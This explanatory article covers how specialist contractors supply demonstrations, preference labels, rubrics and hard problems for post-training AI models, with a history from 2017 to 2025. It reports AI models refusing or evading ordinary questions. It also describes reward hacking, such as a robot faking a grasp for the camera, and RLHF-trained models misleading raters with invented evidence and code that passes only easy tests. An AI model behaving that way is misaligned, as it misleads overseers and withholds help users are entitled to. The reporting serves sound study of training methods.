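# Expert human data for training frontier AI models: how specialist contractors supply feedback and why the work keeps changing

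## What specialists supply and how a model learns from it

Expert human data is material that people with professional or academic training produce for AI companies to train or test models on. Doctors, lawyers, bankers, scientists and programmers make it, mostly as independent contractors. Providers such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake and Turing sell finished data, or access to the specialists who make it, to labs that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

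### What a model has learned before specialists arrive

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the lab runs the model over an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point, training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. A model with only this training continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the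 name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

That further training is called post-training, and nearly everything specialists make is used in it or in tests of its results. Post-training teaches a model to answer in a useful form. It can also teach things missing from the pretraining text, and in the professions a good deal is missing. The web has plenty of statutes, judgments, legal textbooks and signed contracts, but far less about how a lawyer thinks while reviewing a draft. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview recorded in October 2025, Mercor's chief executive argued that in many areas of law nobody has written down the right way to approach a problem. If so, a model can learn it only from data that experts write for post-training. Foody's company sells this kind of data, which is a reason for some skepticism,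 but the claim is plausible anyway. Client files are confidential, and a signed contract doesn't show which clauses a lawyer decided were not worth contesting.

A hypothetical contract review illustrates the knowledge specialists supply. A vaccine maker asks its lawyer to review a refrigerated warehouse operator's draft contract for storing its stock. Clause 12 limits the operator's liability, for anything that goes wrong, to the fees paid in the preceding three months. At $10,000 a month, that is $30,000, while the stock is usually worth about $2 million. A careless reader misses the gap. A keen junior lawyer notices it and deletes the cap, which the operator will refuse. The experienced lawyer keeps the general cap and asks for a separate, higher cap on loss of goods, set at the level of the operator's insurance, because the operator can agree to that at little cost. A lab that wants its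 model to give this advice can buy the lawyer's knowledge in several forms.

### Demonstrations

The most direct form is a demonstration, an example of good work for the model to imitate. The lawyer hands over a prompt (the draft contract and the client's request) and an ideal answer, here a page of advice with clause 12 redrafted. Training on demonstrations usually goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning, and it repeats the prediction exercise of pretraining with one change that Lambert describes: the tokens of the prompt do not count, so the model learns to write answers and not to predict requests. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens w1 to wn, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

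loss = −[log p(w1 | x) + log p(w2 | x, w1) + … + log p(wn | x, w1, …, wn−1)]

Each p is the probability the model assigns to the token the lawyer wrote, given everything before it. Suppose the advice contains "ask for a separate cap", and after "ask for a" the model gives "separate" a probability of 5%. That token adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 30%, the token adds only about 1.2. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so the total probability of alternatives such as "higher" falls.

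The loss doesn't account for why the lawyer chose those words or which tempting answers the lawyer rejected, so the model needs many examples to learn a habit that carries over to other contracts.

The classic use of the method is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors were general raters, people hired to write or judge answers but not for their knowledge of a particular field. Even so, GPT-3 trained on their demonstrations did slightly better on real customers' prompts than GPT-3 trained on two large public collections of language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this partly to the public collections leaning towards tasks that a computer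 can grade easily, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

Labs now need people to write fewer example answers. According to Lambert, strong models write better ones than most human writers can produce in quantity, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

### Preference labels

Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, and preference labels take advantage of this. Suppose the lawyer sees two model-written answers to the vaccine maker's request. Answer A strikes out the cap, and answer B proposes a second cap tied to the insurance. The lawyer picks B, and that choice is recorded as a preference label. The label shows only that the lawyer judged B better than A, so both answers may be poor or both may be sound.

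One choice says little about the next contract, so the lab trains a reward model to generalise from thousands of them. A reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it gives a single number, the reward r, for any prompt and answer. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, connects those numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

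The probability that a person prefers one answer to the other depends only on the gap between their scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If one answer scores one point higher, the probability that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A three-point gap gives about 95%.

Training starts from the choices people made and adjusts the reward model until the formula gives those choices a high probability. The loss is −log P(the preferred answer wins). Suppose the reward model already scores B one point above A. The lawyer chose B, so the loss is 0.31 and the weights barely change. Had the lawyer chosen A, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have moved the two scores towards each other and eventually reversed their order.

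To get more data from each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time; ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, which gives a rough measure of the noise in the data. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of people outside their training group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people inside it. The reward models had therefore learned mostly preferences that these contractors shared and only slightly individual tastes, though all the contractors were hired through the same two channels.

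A lab can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that this method avoids generating new answers during training.

### Reinforcement learning and the measures it needs

Reinforcement learning uses scores to train the model. The lab gives the model a task and has it produce several complete attempts, which differ because the choice of each token is partly random. A verifier, which is any procedure that scores attempts, gives each one a number. The reward model can serve as the verifier. An algorithm then changes the weights so that the tokens in high-scoring attempts become more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so, and the process repeats with the updated model. Nobody has to give the model the right answer, but the model must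 sometimes produce a good attempt, and the verifier must give it a high score. If the algorithm works by comparing attempts with one another, the model learns nothing from a round in which they all score the same.

For this stage, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, since the reward model scored the answers. Contractors later preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. But a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model under training can drift towards answers that score well without being good. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

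No reward model is necessary when an answer is plainly right or wrong. The specialist supplies a question and its correct answer, and a short program gives the model 1 if its answer matches and 0 if not. For programming problems, a set of software tests checks the answer. The lawyer might write a question in which the warehouse contract began eight weeks ago, the client has paid $20,000 so far, and a power failure has just ruined $1.4 million of vaccine. The model has to work out the most the client can recover, assuming a court enforces clause 12. The correct answer is $20,000, and a model that multiplies three months by $10,000 gets it wrong. The question is a fair test of reading, but it leaves out the lawyer's best idea, the separate cap, because a negotiating position has no single correct value for a program to check against.

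A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer to one task. The lawyer's rubric might give five points for noticing that the cap covers loss of goods, four for comparing it with the value of the stock, five for proposing a separate cap tied to the insurance and three for leaving the general cap in place. A model grader, a language model used to score another model's work, checks the answer against each criterion, and the share of points earned becomes the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an answer key is mathematically a rubric with one criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites an experiment in which training on both answer keys and rubrics beat training on either alone.

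An environment is a simulated workspace where the model has to do the job as well as describe it. In the warehouse case, the specialist would supply the client's email, a folder of contracts, the operator's insurance certificate and a verifier. The model would have to find the right draft, edit it and send it back, and the verifier would check the resulting file.

The lab can also keep any of these tasks out of training and use them only to measure a model. The specialist does the same work either way. A set of tasks used for measurement is called an evaluation, or a benchmark if it is published. If three of a model's ten attempts at the warehouse task meet the lawyer's standard, its pass rate on that task is 30%. Training on an evaluation makes it unreliable, because a high score may then reflect familiarity with those tasks.

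### Examples to imitate and measures of success

On Conversations with Tyler, Foody said the trade supplies two things, outputs for a model to learn from and ways to measure success, and he called the second more valuable. Demonstrations are in the first group, while answer keys, rubrics, environments and evaluations are in the second. Preference labels start as a record of choices and become a way to measure success once a reward model has learned from them.

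The difference in value comes from reuse. Lambert writes that standard training on demonstrations makes one or two passes over the data, whereas training against checkable answers can make hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems. Labs can repeat demonstrations too. Ouyang and colleagues made sixteen passes over theirs, and people's ratings of the model kept improving even though, by the loss on held-back examples, it had begun to overfit after the first. But the lawyer's page of advice contains the same words on every pass, while the lawyer's rubric is applied to new attempts each time, including mistakes the lawyer never thought of and solutions the lawyer would not have written. Reuse also multiplies errors, so if the lawyer puts the wrong figure in an answer key, training will reward that figure every time.

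Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI compared training on expert demonstrations with training on expert rubrics, using HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations graded with physicians' rubrics. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 20.4% after learning to imitate expert answers and 34.8% after reinforcement learning against the human-written rubrics. The gap is large, but the test favoured the second method because it used the same kind of rubrics for grading, and results from one small model in one field cannot establish which method is better for frontier systems. Specialists' demonstrations can also help produce rubrics. When a language model wrote the rubrics, the score was 35.9% when that model was given a reference answer and 32.0% when it was not.

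### What passes between lab, provider and specialist

The lab pays the provider and sends it detailed instructions. For preference work, the lab also has to supply answers from its current models because, as Lambert explains, labels help most when they concern the kind of text the model in training produces. The provider pays the specialists and passes on the instructions, and the specialists send back prompts, answers, choices or criteria. The provider typically delivers this work to the lab in weekly batches, and the lab can expect to discard more of the early work while the two sides figure out what the lab wants.

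A single job often mixes several forms. Horgan's *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026) reprints a recruiting email from Mercor that offers work writing prompts and reference answers and grading model output. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a contractor, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They invented questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours and then went on to reviewers. In the terms used here, Katya was producing a demonstration and a rubric for the same prompt.

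Specialists get less information in return. Katya's managers referred to the lab only as "the client" and never explained what the project was for. Labs tell the public little more. *claude fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's system card for two of its 2026 models, mentions "public and private datasets" among the training material. *Anthropic*, a summary of an earlier card, adds that the company works with data platforms on preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

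## 2017 to 2024: why general raters gave way to specialists

The first people AI labs paid to compare outputs needed no expertise, because anyone could see which output was better. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI applied the method to two-second video clips, then to summaries of Reddit posts, and then to a language model's responses to customers' prompts. They also put more work into choosing and training raters. But even a careful rater can't judge an answer without knowing enough to tell whether it is right, and by 2024 models were giving many answers that only a specialist could check.

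### Clips of robots and video games, 2017

Some goals, such as a backflip, are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked in which clip better things happened. Contractors could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model to these choices. They used this model to train the software that controlled the robot or played the game, while contractors kept supplying new comparisons.

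Christiano and colleagues, from OpenAI and DeepMind, called their raters non-experts and described no screening test. Contractors got a sentence or two about each task and a short guide to good and bad events (in Pong, getting the ball past the opponent's paddle is good). They played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, then took three to five seconds per comparison. The team did not report how often contractors agreed with one another or with the researchers, but built the reward model on the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time.

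That was enough for simple goals. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true score in eight simulated robotics tasks, although an author had to do the rating for two of them. Results on Atari games were more mixed. Training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer error-free labels from a computer, and in Q*bert the software never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time. Five thousand labels would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25.

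However, when the team collected all the labels at the beginning of training, the software soon did things that the labels did not cover. One program learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. A lab therefore has to keep buying new labels during training.

OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences*, also warned that the method performs only as well as the rater's intuition about what correct behaviour looks like. In one case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

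### Summaries of Reddit posts, 2020

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language models that wrote very short summaries of Reddit posts. The task still suited general raters because the OpenAI team used only forums that the general public could understand, and raters needed to read only the post to judge its summary.

The main change was in how researchers managed the raters. In an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters to apply the researchers' standard. They recruited through Upwork, Scale AI and another labelling company, Lionbridge, and paid by the hour. New raters did paid training on a common set of comparisons, some of which immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who worked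 fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. After that, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could spot raters whose judgments were drifting from the others'. Raters could ask questions in a chat room or at office hours, and the team dismissed the weakest performers. Of the 21 raters who answered a survey, about 85% had at least an undergraduate degree, but only one had a doctorate.

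On the comparisons that the researchers had labelled most heavily, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The raters had therefore learned the standard about as well as anyone could, and most of the remaining disagreement probably came from close calls. When researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. Across the training data, raters agreed with one another 72% of the time, and taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected only one label per comparison, because it preferred more comparisons to cleaner labels. Dropping the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model.

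A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on this feedback, wrote summaries that people preferred to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained some of their advantage, but most of it remained after correcting for length.

### InstructGPT's screening test, 2022

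With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues moved from one task to almost anything a customer might ask, including requests on sensitive or controversial subjects, and they designed their screening test with those subjects in mind. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, ranked model answers by quality, and wrote replies to delicate prompts, but the test did not measure their knowledge of medicine, law or chemistry. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and on ranking, and six out of seven for the written replies.

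Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters without screening to check the results. These raters agreed with one another on 77% of comparisons, slightly more than the 73% among those who had passed the screening test. The test may have picked people who were good at spotting harmful content, but it evidently didn't produce the agreement.

In 85% of comparisons, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should draw only on the supplied text, InstructGPT models invented information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the models also learned unwanted habits from the raters. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, one replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because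 they had instructed raters to reward intellectual humility.

The instructions also generally told raters to skip any comparison they lacked the expertise to judge. This was sensible while such comparisons were rare, and in 2022 code and languages other than English made up a tiny part of the data. But a skipped comparison produces no label, so the model gets no correction on subjects its raters don't know. This became a bigger problem as people used models for more specialist work.

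### Science questions that a web search cannot settle

GPQA, a benchmark that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, measured the gap between specialists and skilled people from outside their field. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises its design. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions with four options each, designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field then tried them with unrestricted web access, spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. They got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed.

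These scores allow a rough estimate of how accurate each group's preference labels would be. Suppose that a person either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the four options. If x is the share of questions the person knows, the expected score is x + (1 − x)/4. The outsider's score of 34% then implies that x is 12%, and the specialist's score of 65% implies 53%. Now suppose each person compares two model answers, one right and one wrong, and picks at random when they don't know. The outsider would choose the right answer 56% of the time (0.12 + 0.88/2) and the specialist 77%.

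GPQA was designed to be hard for outsiders, so the gap between specialists and outsiders would be smaller on ordinary requests. But its questions are the kind on which labs wanted models to improve. The 198-question Diamond subset includes only those that both specialist checkers got right and most outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when GPQA came out, and later models did much better. To keep improving a model on such questions, a lab needs people who can tell when its answers are wrong.

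In principle a lab could still use labels that are right only 56% of the time, because random errors cancel out over enough labels, but errors that lean the same way don't cancel out. If raters who can't check an answer tend to choose the more confident or better-referenced one, the reward model learns to give higher scores for confidence and references, and buying more labels reinforces the mistake.

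### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method the OpenAI teams had developed, to train small open models on two tasks with known right answers. They then compared how often people misjudged the results before and after training.

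In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and generated an argument for it. The raters were 35 native English speakers from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct, and could run their own tests.

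Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from different models. They rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that people typically write two or three simple tests.

| Training | Rise in raters' approval | All answers misjudged, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
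|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct answers barely changed. When the model was trained with the reward model for the reading task, raters were wrong on 58.5% of two-way choices, worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for a wrong choice, where the original model had sometimes switched sides midway. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few tests raters wrote. The programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

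These numbers may not be reliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for a 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and write in a forum version of the critique that this is clearly true in theory and has happened in practice.

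There is therefore still good reason to want raters who can check an answer, but the best-known estimate of the damage done by raters who can't is now in serious doubt. Wen and colleagues also didn't compare raters of different ability, so even the original figures don't measure how much better specialists would have done.

### Crowd workers who used ChatGPT

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, labs also faced the risk that general raters were not doing the work themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested for this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In June 2023 they paid workers $1 each to condense abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to about 100 words, a job they estimated would take four minutes. They received 46 distinct summaries.

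Off-the-shelf detectors were not good enough to sort these summaries (one caught only six of ten that the researchers had made with ChatGPT), so Veselovsky and colleagues trained their own classifier on 320 ChatGPT summaries and on summaries that people had written for an older study of the same abstracts. It was 99% accurate in tests. It rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely. The researchers had also logged keystrokes. The classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, and most of those it did flag had little text in common with the abstract, so the workers had evidently pasted them from somewhere else.

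The sample is very small, and the 95% confidence interval for the higher estimate runs from 31% to 61%. ChatGPT can also summarise text in seconds, so the figures do not apply directly to tasks such as clicking on the better of two answers. But demonstrations are written text too, and a lab that pays a person for one and gets ChatGPT's output has wasted its money, since it could have prompted a model itself for less. Specialists can also be tempted to paste from a chatbot, so providers still have to check for it.

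### Hiring people who could judge the answers

One response was to recruit people who knew the subject. The change is easier to see in NVIDIA's public datasets than at labs that keep their data private. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States rated model answers, and Scale AI had people review every annotation at least twice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions, with entry requirements that varied by subject. Annotators for science, technology, engineering and mathematics needed a relevant degree, those for code needed work experience as software engineers, and those for 13 languages other than English had to be fluent. The other 46% of the data came from general prompts, which had no such requirements.

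Starting in August 2024, three to five people independently compared each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use a language model. For code, they also judged whether the program had enough comments and followed established style, which working programmers notice but software tests don't measure. Wang and colleagues then kept the three judgements that agreed most closely for each pair, and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely.

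To measure agreement they used a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

This kappa counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The science annotators reached 0.894 and the programmers 0.897, practically the same as the 0.896 that general annotators scored on the general prompts. These values can't be compared directly with InstructGPT's 73%, because kappa is a different measure and discarding the outlying judgements helped to raise it. Labs that require degrees hope annotators will agree on the *right* answer, but kappa can't show whether they did, since two people can share a misconception.

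Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two benchmarks of how well a model picks the better of two answers. That was about ten percentage points above the best earlier reward models. The improvement can't be attributed to the specialists alone, because the dataset was also more than four times as large as its predecessor and covered a wider range of tasks.

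Wang and colleagues cited AI labs' hiring as evidence that specialists are valuable. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had access to the strongest models in the world but were still hiring human specialists to annotate data. As of 2025, Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well a language model told to play a specialist could match a real one. The hiring is fairly good evidence, though indirect, because a lab that could get the same labels from its own model would have good reason to stop paying specialists for them.

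Hiring specialists is expensive because each field needs its own pool of people. A chemist is no more qualified than a general rater to judge an answer about contract law. Specialists also make mistakes in their own fields, and those tested for GPQA missed about a third of the questions.

### Replacing the rater with a model

Another response was to have AI do the judging. This began before GPQA, with a problem that had little to do with expertise. Anthropic's crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the crowd workers' labels on harm with AI judgments based on roughly ten written principles, called a constitution.

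In the method's first stage, a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. It then repeatedly criticises and rewrites each answer, using a principle drawn at random each time. Fine-tuning on the final versions gives a less harmful model. In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human preference labels on harm. Bai and colleagues mixed them with human labels on helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used that model for reinforcement learning.

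Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than an equally helpful one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favoured the new assistant, because the crowd workers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Still, the method fixed the original problem, and it let Anthropic change its policy on harm by editing a principle instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

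Constitutional AI worked because large models could already recognise harm quite well. On 438 test comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, models that reasoned step by step performed nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But a principle can't supply knowledge that the judging model lacks, so telling it to prefer the more accurate diagnosis is of little use if it doesn't know the diagnosis. Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness. They also noted that AI supervision can work for stronger models only if the supervisor's abilities grow too, and warned that automating these decisions might make them harder to see.

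Others soon used AI judges more widely, including for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues describe two public datasets from late 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, in which GPT-4 did all the labelling. The labels were better than those from loosely supervised crowd workers, but they could only be as accurate as GPT-4. On RewardBench, another benchmark that tests choices between answers, GPT-4 picked the better answer 86% of the time, well behind the best reward models trained on careful human labels. It also tended to favour its own answers. OpenAI's terms of use limited what companies could do with the data. Model graders that apply a specialist's rubric, a later development, avoid some of these problems because the knowledge comes from a person.

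### Giving the rater a critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) kept the human rater and added an AI assistant. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to read a question and an answer containing code and comment on the errors.

The main difficulty was that raters might not be able to tell whether a criticism of something obscure was right. The team therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The same contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. The team trained a reward model on their ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

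The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred a model's critique to a human one 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews. The next was that people lacked specific knowledge, such as of a particular Python library, so some of these tasks already needed someone more specialized than an experienced programmer.

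Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. In this experiment, the contractors mainly helped by catching these false alarms, since they often deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added their own.

The team also ran the critic over ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases lowered the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers in the first group. But they show that a single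 human rating missed many errors that people would recognize once they were pointed out.

McAleese and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that a model trained on the improved labels would write better code. They acknowledged that a critic with consistent biases could make the labels worse. The programs were mostly short, and the critic still reported many bugs that did not exist. They also expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to judge models' work reliably. A critic would then have to explain errors well enough for people to confirm ones they could not have found themselves. Earlier experiments had shown that AI assistance can help people in this situation, but those experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judges had not read.

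Even with CriticGPT, OpenAI still needed skilled people, but for different work. The contractors who planted bugs had access to a critic and had to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. The team gave them an updated critic twice during the project.

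## 2024 and 2025: writing problems that models still get wrong

The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT had to find something the model would miss. In 2024 and 2025, labs wanted much more of this kind of work, in mathematics, science and other fields, because they had begun training models on large numbers of problems whose answers a program can check. Many specialists stopped judging answers and started writing problems, each with a correct answer that the model didn't reliably reach. As models improved, more of their apparent failures turned out to be mistakes in the specialists' answers.

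### Training on checkable answers

This kind of training spread with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The program scores each attempt 1 or 0 based only on the final answer. But reinforcement learning makes all the tokens in a successful attempt more probable, including the working, so habits that tend to produce right answers, such as checking a sum a second way, become more common even if nobody has demonstrated them.

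Unlike a specialist who judges a model's answers, one who writes an answer key never sees the attempts that a program will score with it, and so must put all their judgement into the problem and its key beforehand.

### What a usable problem needs

A problem needs one answer that any competent person in the field would accept. The question about the spoiled vaccine has a single answer, $20,000, only because it includes the instruction to assume that a court enforces clause 12. Without that instruction, a good lawyer could reasonably argue for a larger sum and would be marked wrong.

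The answer also has to be easy to check, which is difficult when it is a formula, because physicists can write the same expression in many equivalent ways, with different symbols for the same quantity. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 50 research problems in theoretical physics, uses numerical answers instead. One problem originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The team added values for the axion's mass and speed, the refractive index and other quantities, and asked for the rate in two cases. A short program can then compare the numbers, which avoids relying on a language model that might make mistakes when comparing formulas.

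A model shouldn't be able to guess the answer. A model that picks at random on a four-option multiple-choice question has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.75⁸), and training then reinforces whatever working came before the lucky guess. Random guesses are practically never right when the answer is a long decimal. For similar reasons, the answer shouldn't be on the web or in the model's pretraining text.

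All this makes problems slow to write, but writers have an advantage over solvers. Most of the physicists who contributed to *TheoPhysEval* took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its parameters, so they could reuse their own code. One problem about black holes took a physicist who had worked on the original paper about a day to write. Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days to solve it without AI, and that few had the right background.

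### Why the difficulty has to keep moving

The problem also has to be difficult enough for the model in training, but not too difficult. Many algorithms, including the one DeepSeek used for R1, take each attempt's score and subtract the average score of all the attempts at the same problem. They often then divide by the spread of the scores. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so before any division each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, and training makes the successes more probable and the failures less so. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt gets 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem even though the lab has paid for the computing.

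The chance of a useful round depends on the model's pass rate on the problem, p, and the number of attempts, G. If the attempts are independent, they all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, which leaves

P(mixed result) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed result in 8 attempts | In 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
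| 99% | 8% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 6% |

When a model solves a problem 99% of the time, the lab has to run about 13 groups of eight attempts, on average, to get one with both successes and failures, which the model needs in order to learn anything. Increasing the group size from 8 to 64 takes eight times as much computing and still produces a mixed group less than half the time. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time is just as unproductive, because the formula is symmetrical.

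Successful training uses up a problem's value by raising the model's pass rate on it. Labs can make hundreds or thousands of passes over a problem, according to Lambert's textbook, but the model learns from it only while some attempts succeed and others fail. Training on one problem also tends to make similar ones easier, including some that a provider hasn't sold yet. Solved problems are still useful for checking that later models haven't got worse, but labs need far fewer problems for that. To keep improving the model, labs have to buy harder problems, and contractors have reported that failures became harder to find.

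Training and testing need problems of different difficulty. The ideal training problem is one the model solves about half the time. A problem it never solves is useless for training until a better model is available, but it may be right for a test that has to last a few years.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Labs keep most of their training problems private. The best public view of this kind of work is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built with the provider Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how they made it. Leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, so the organisers wanted questions at the limit of what human experts know.

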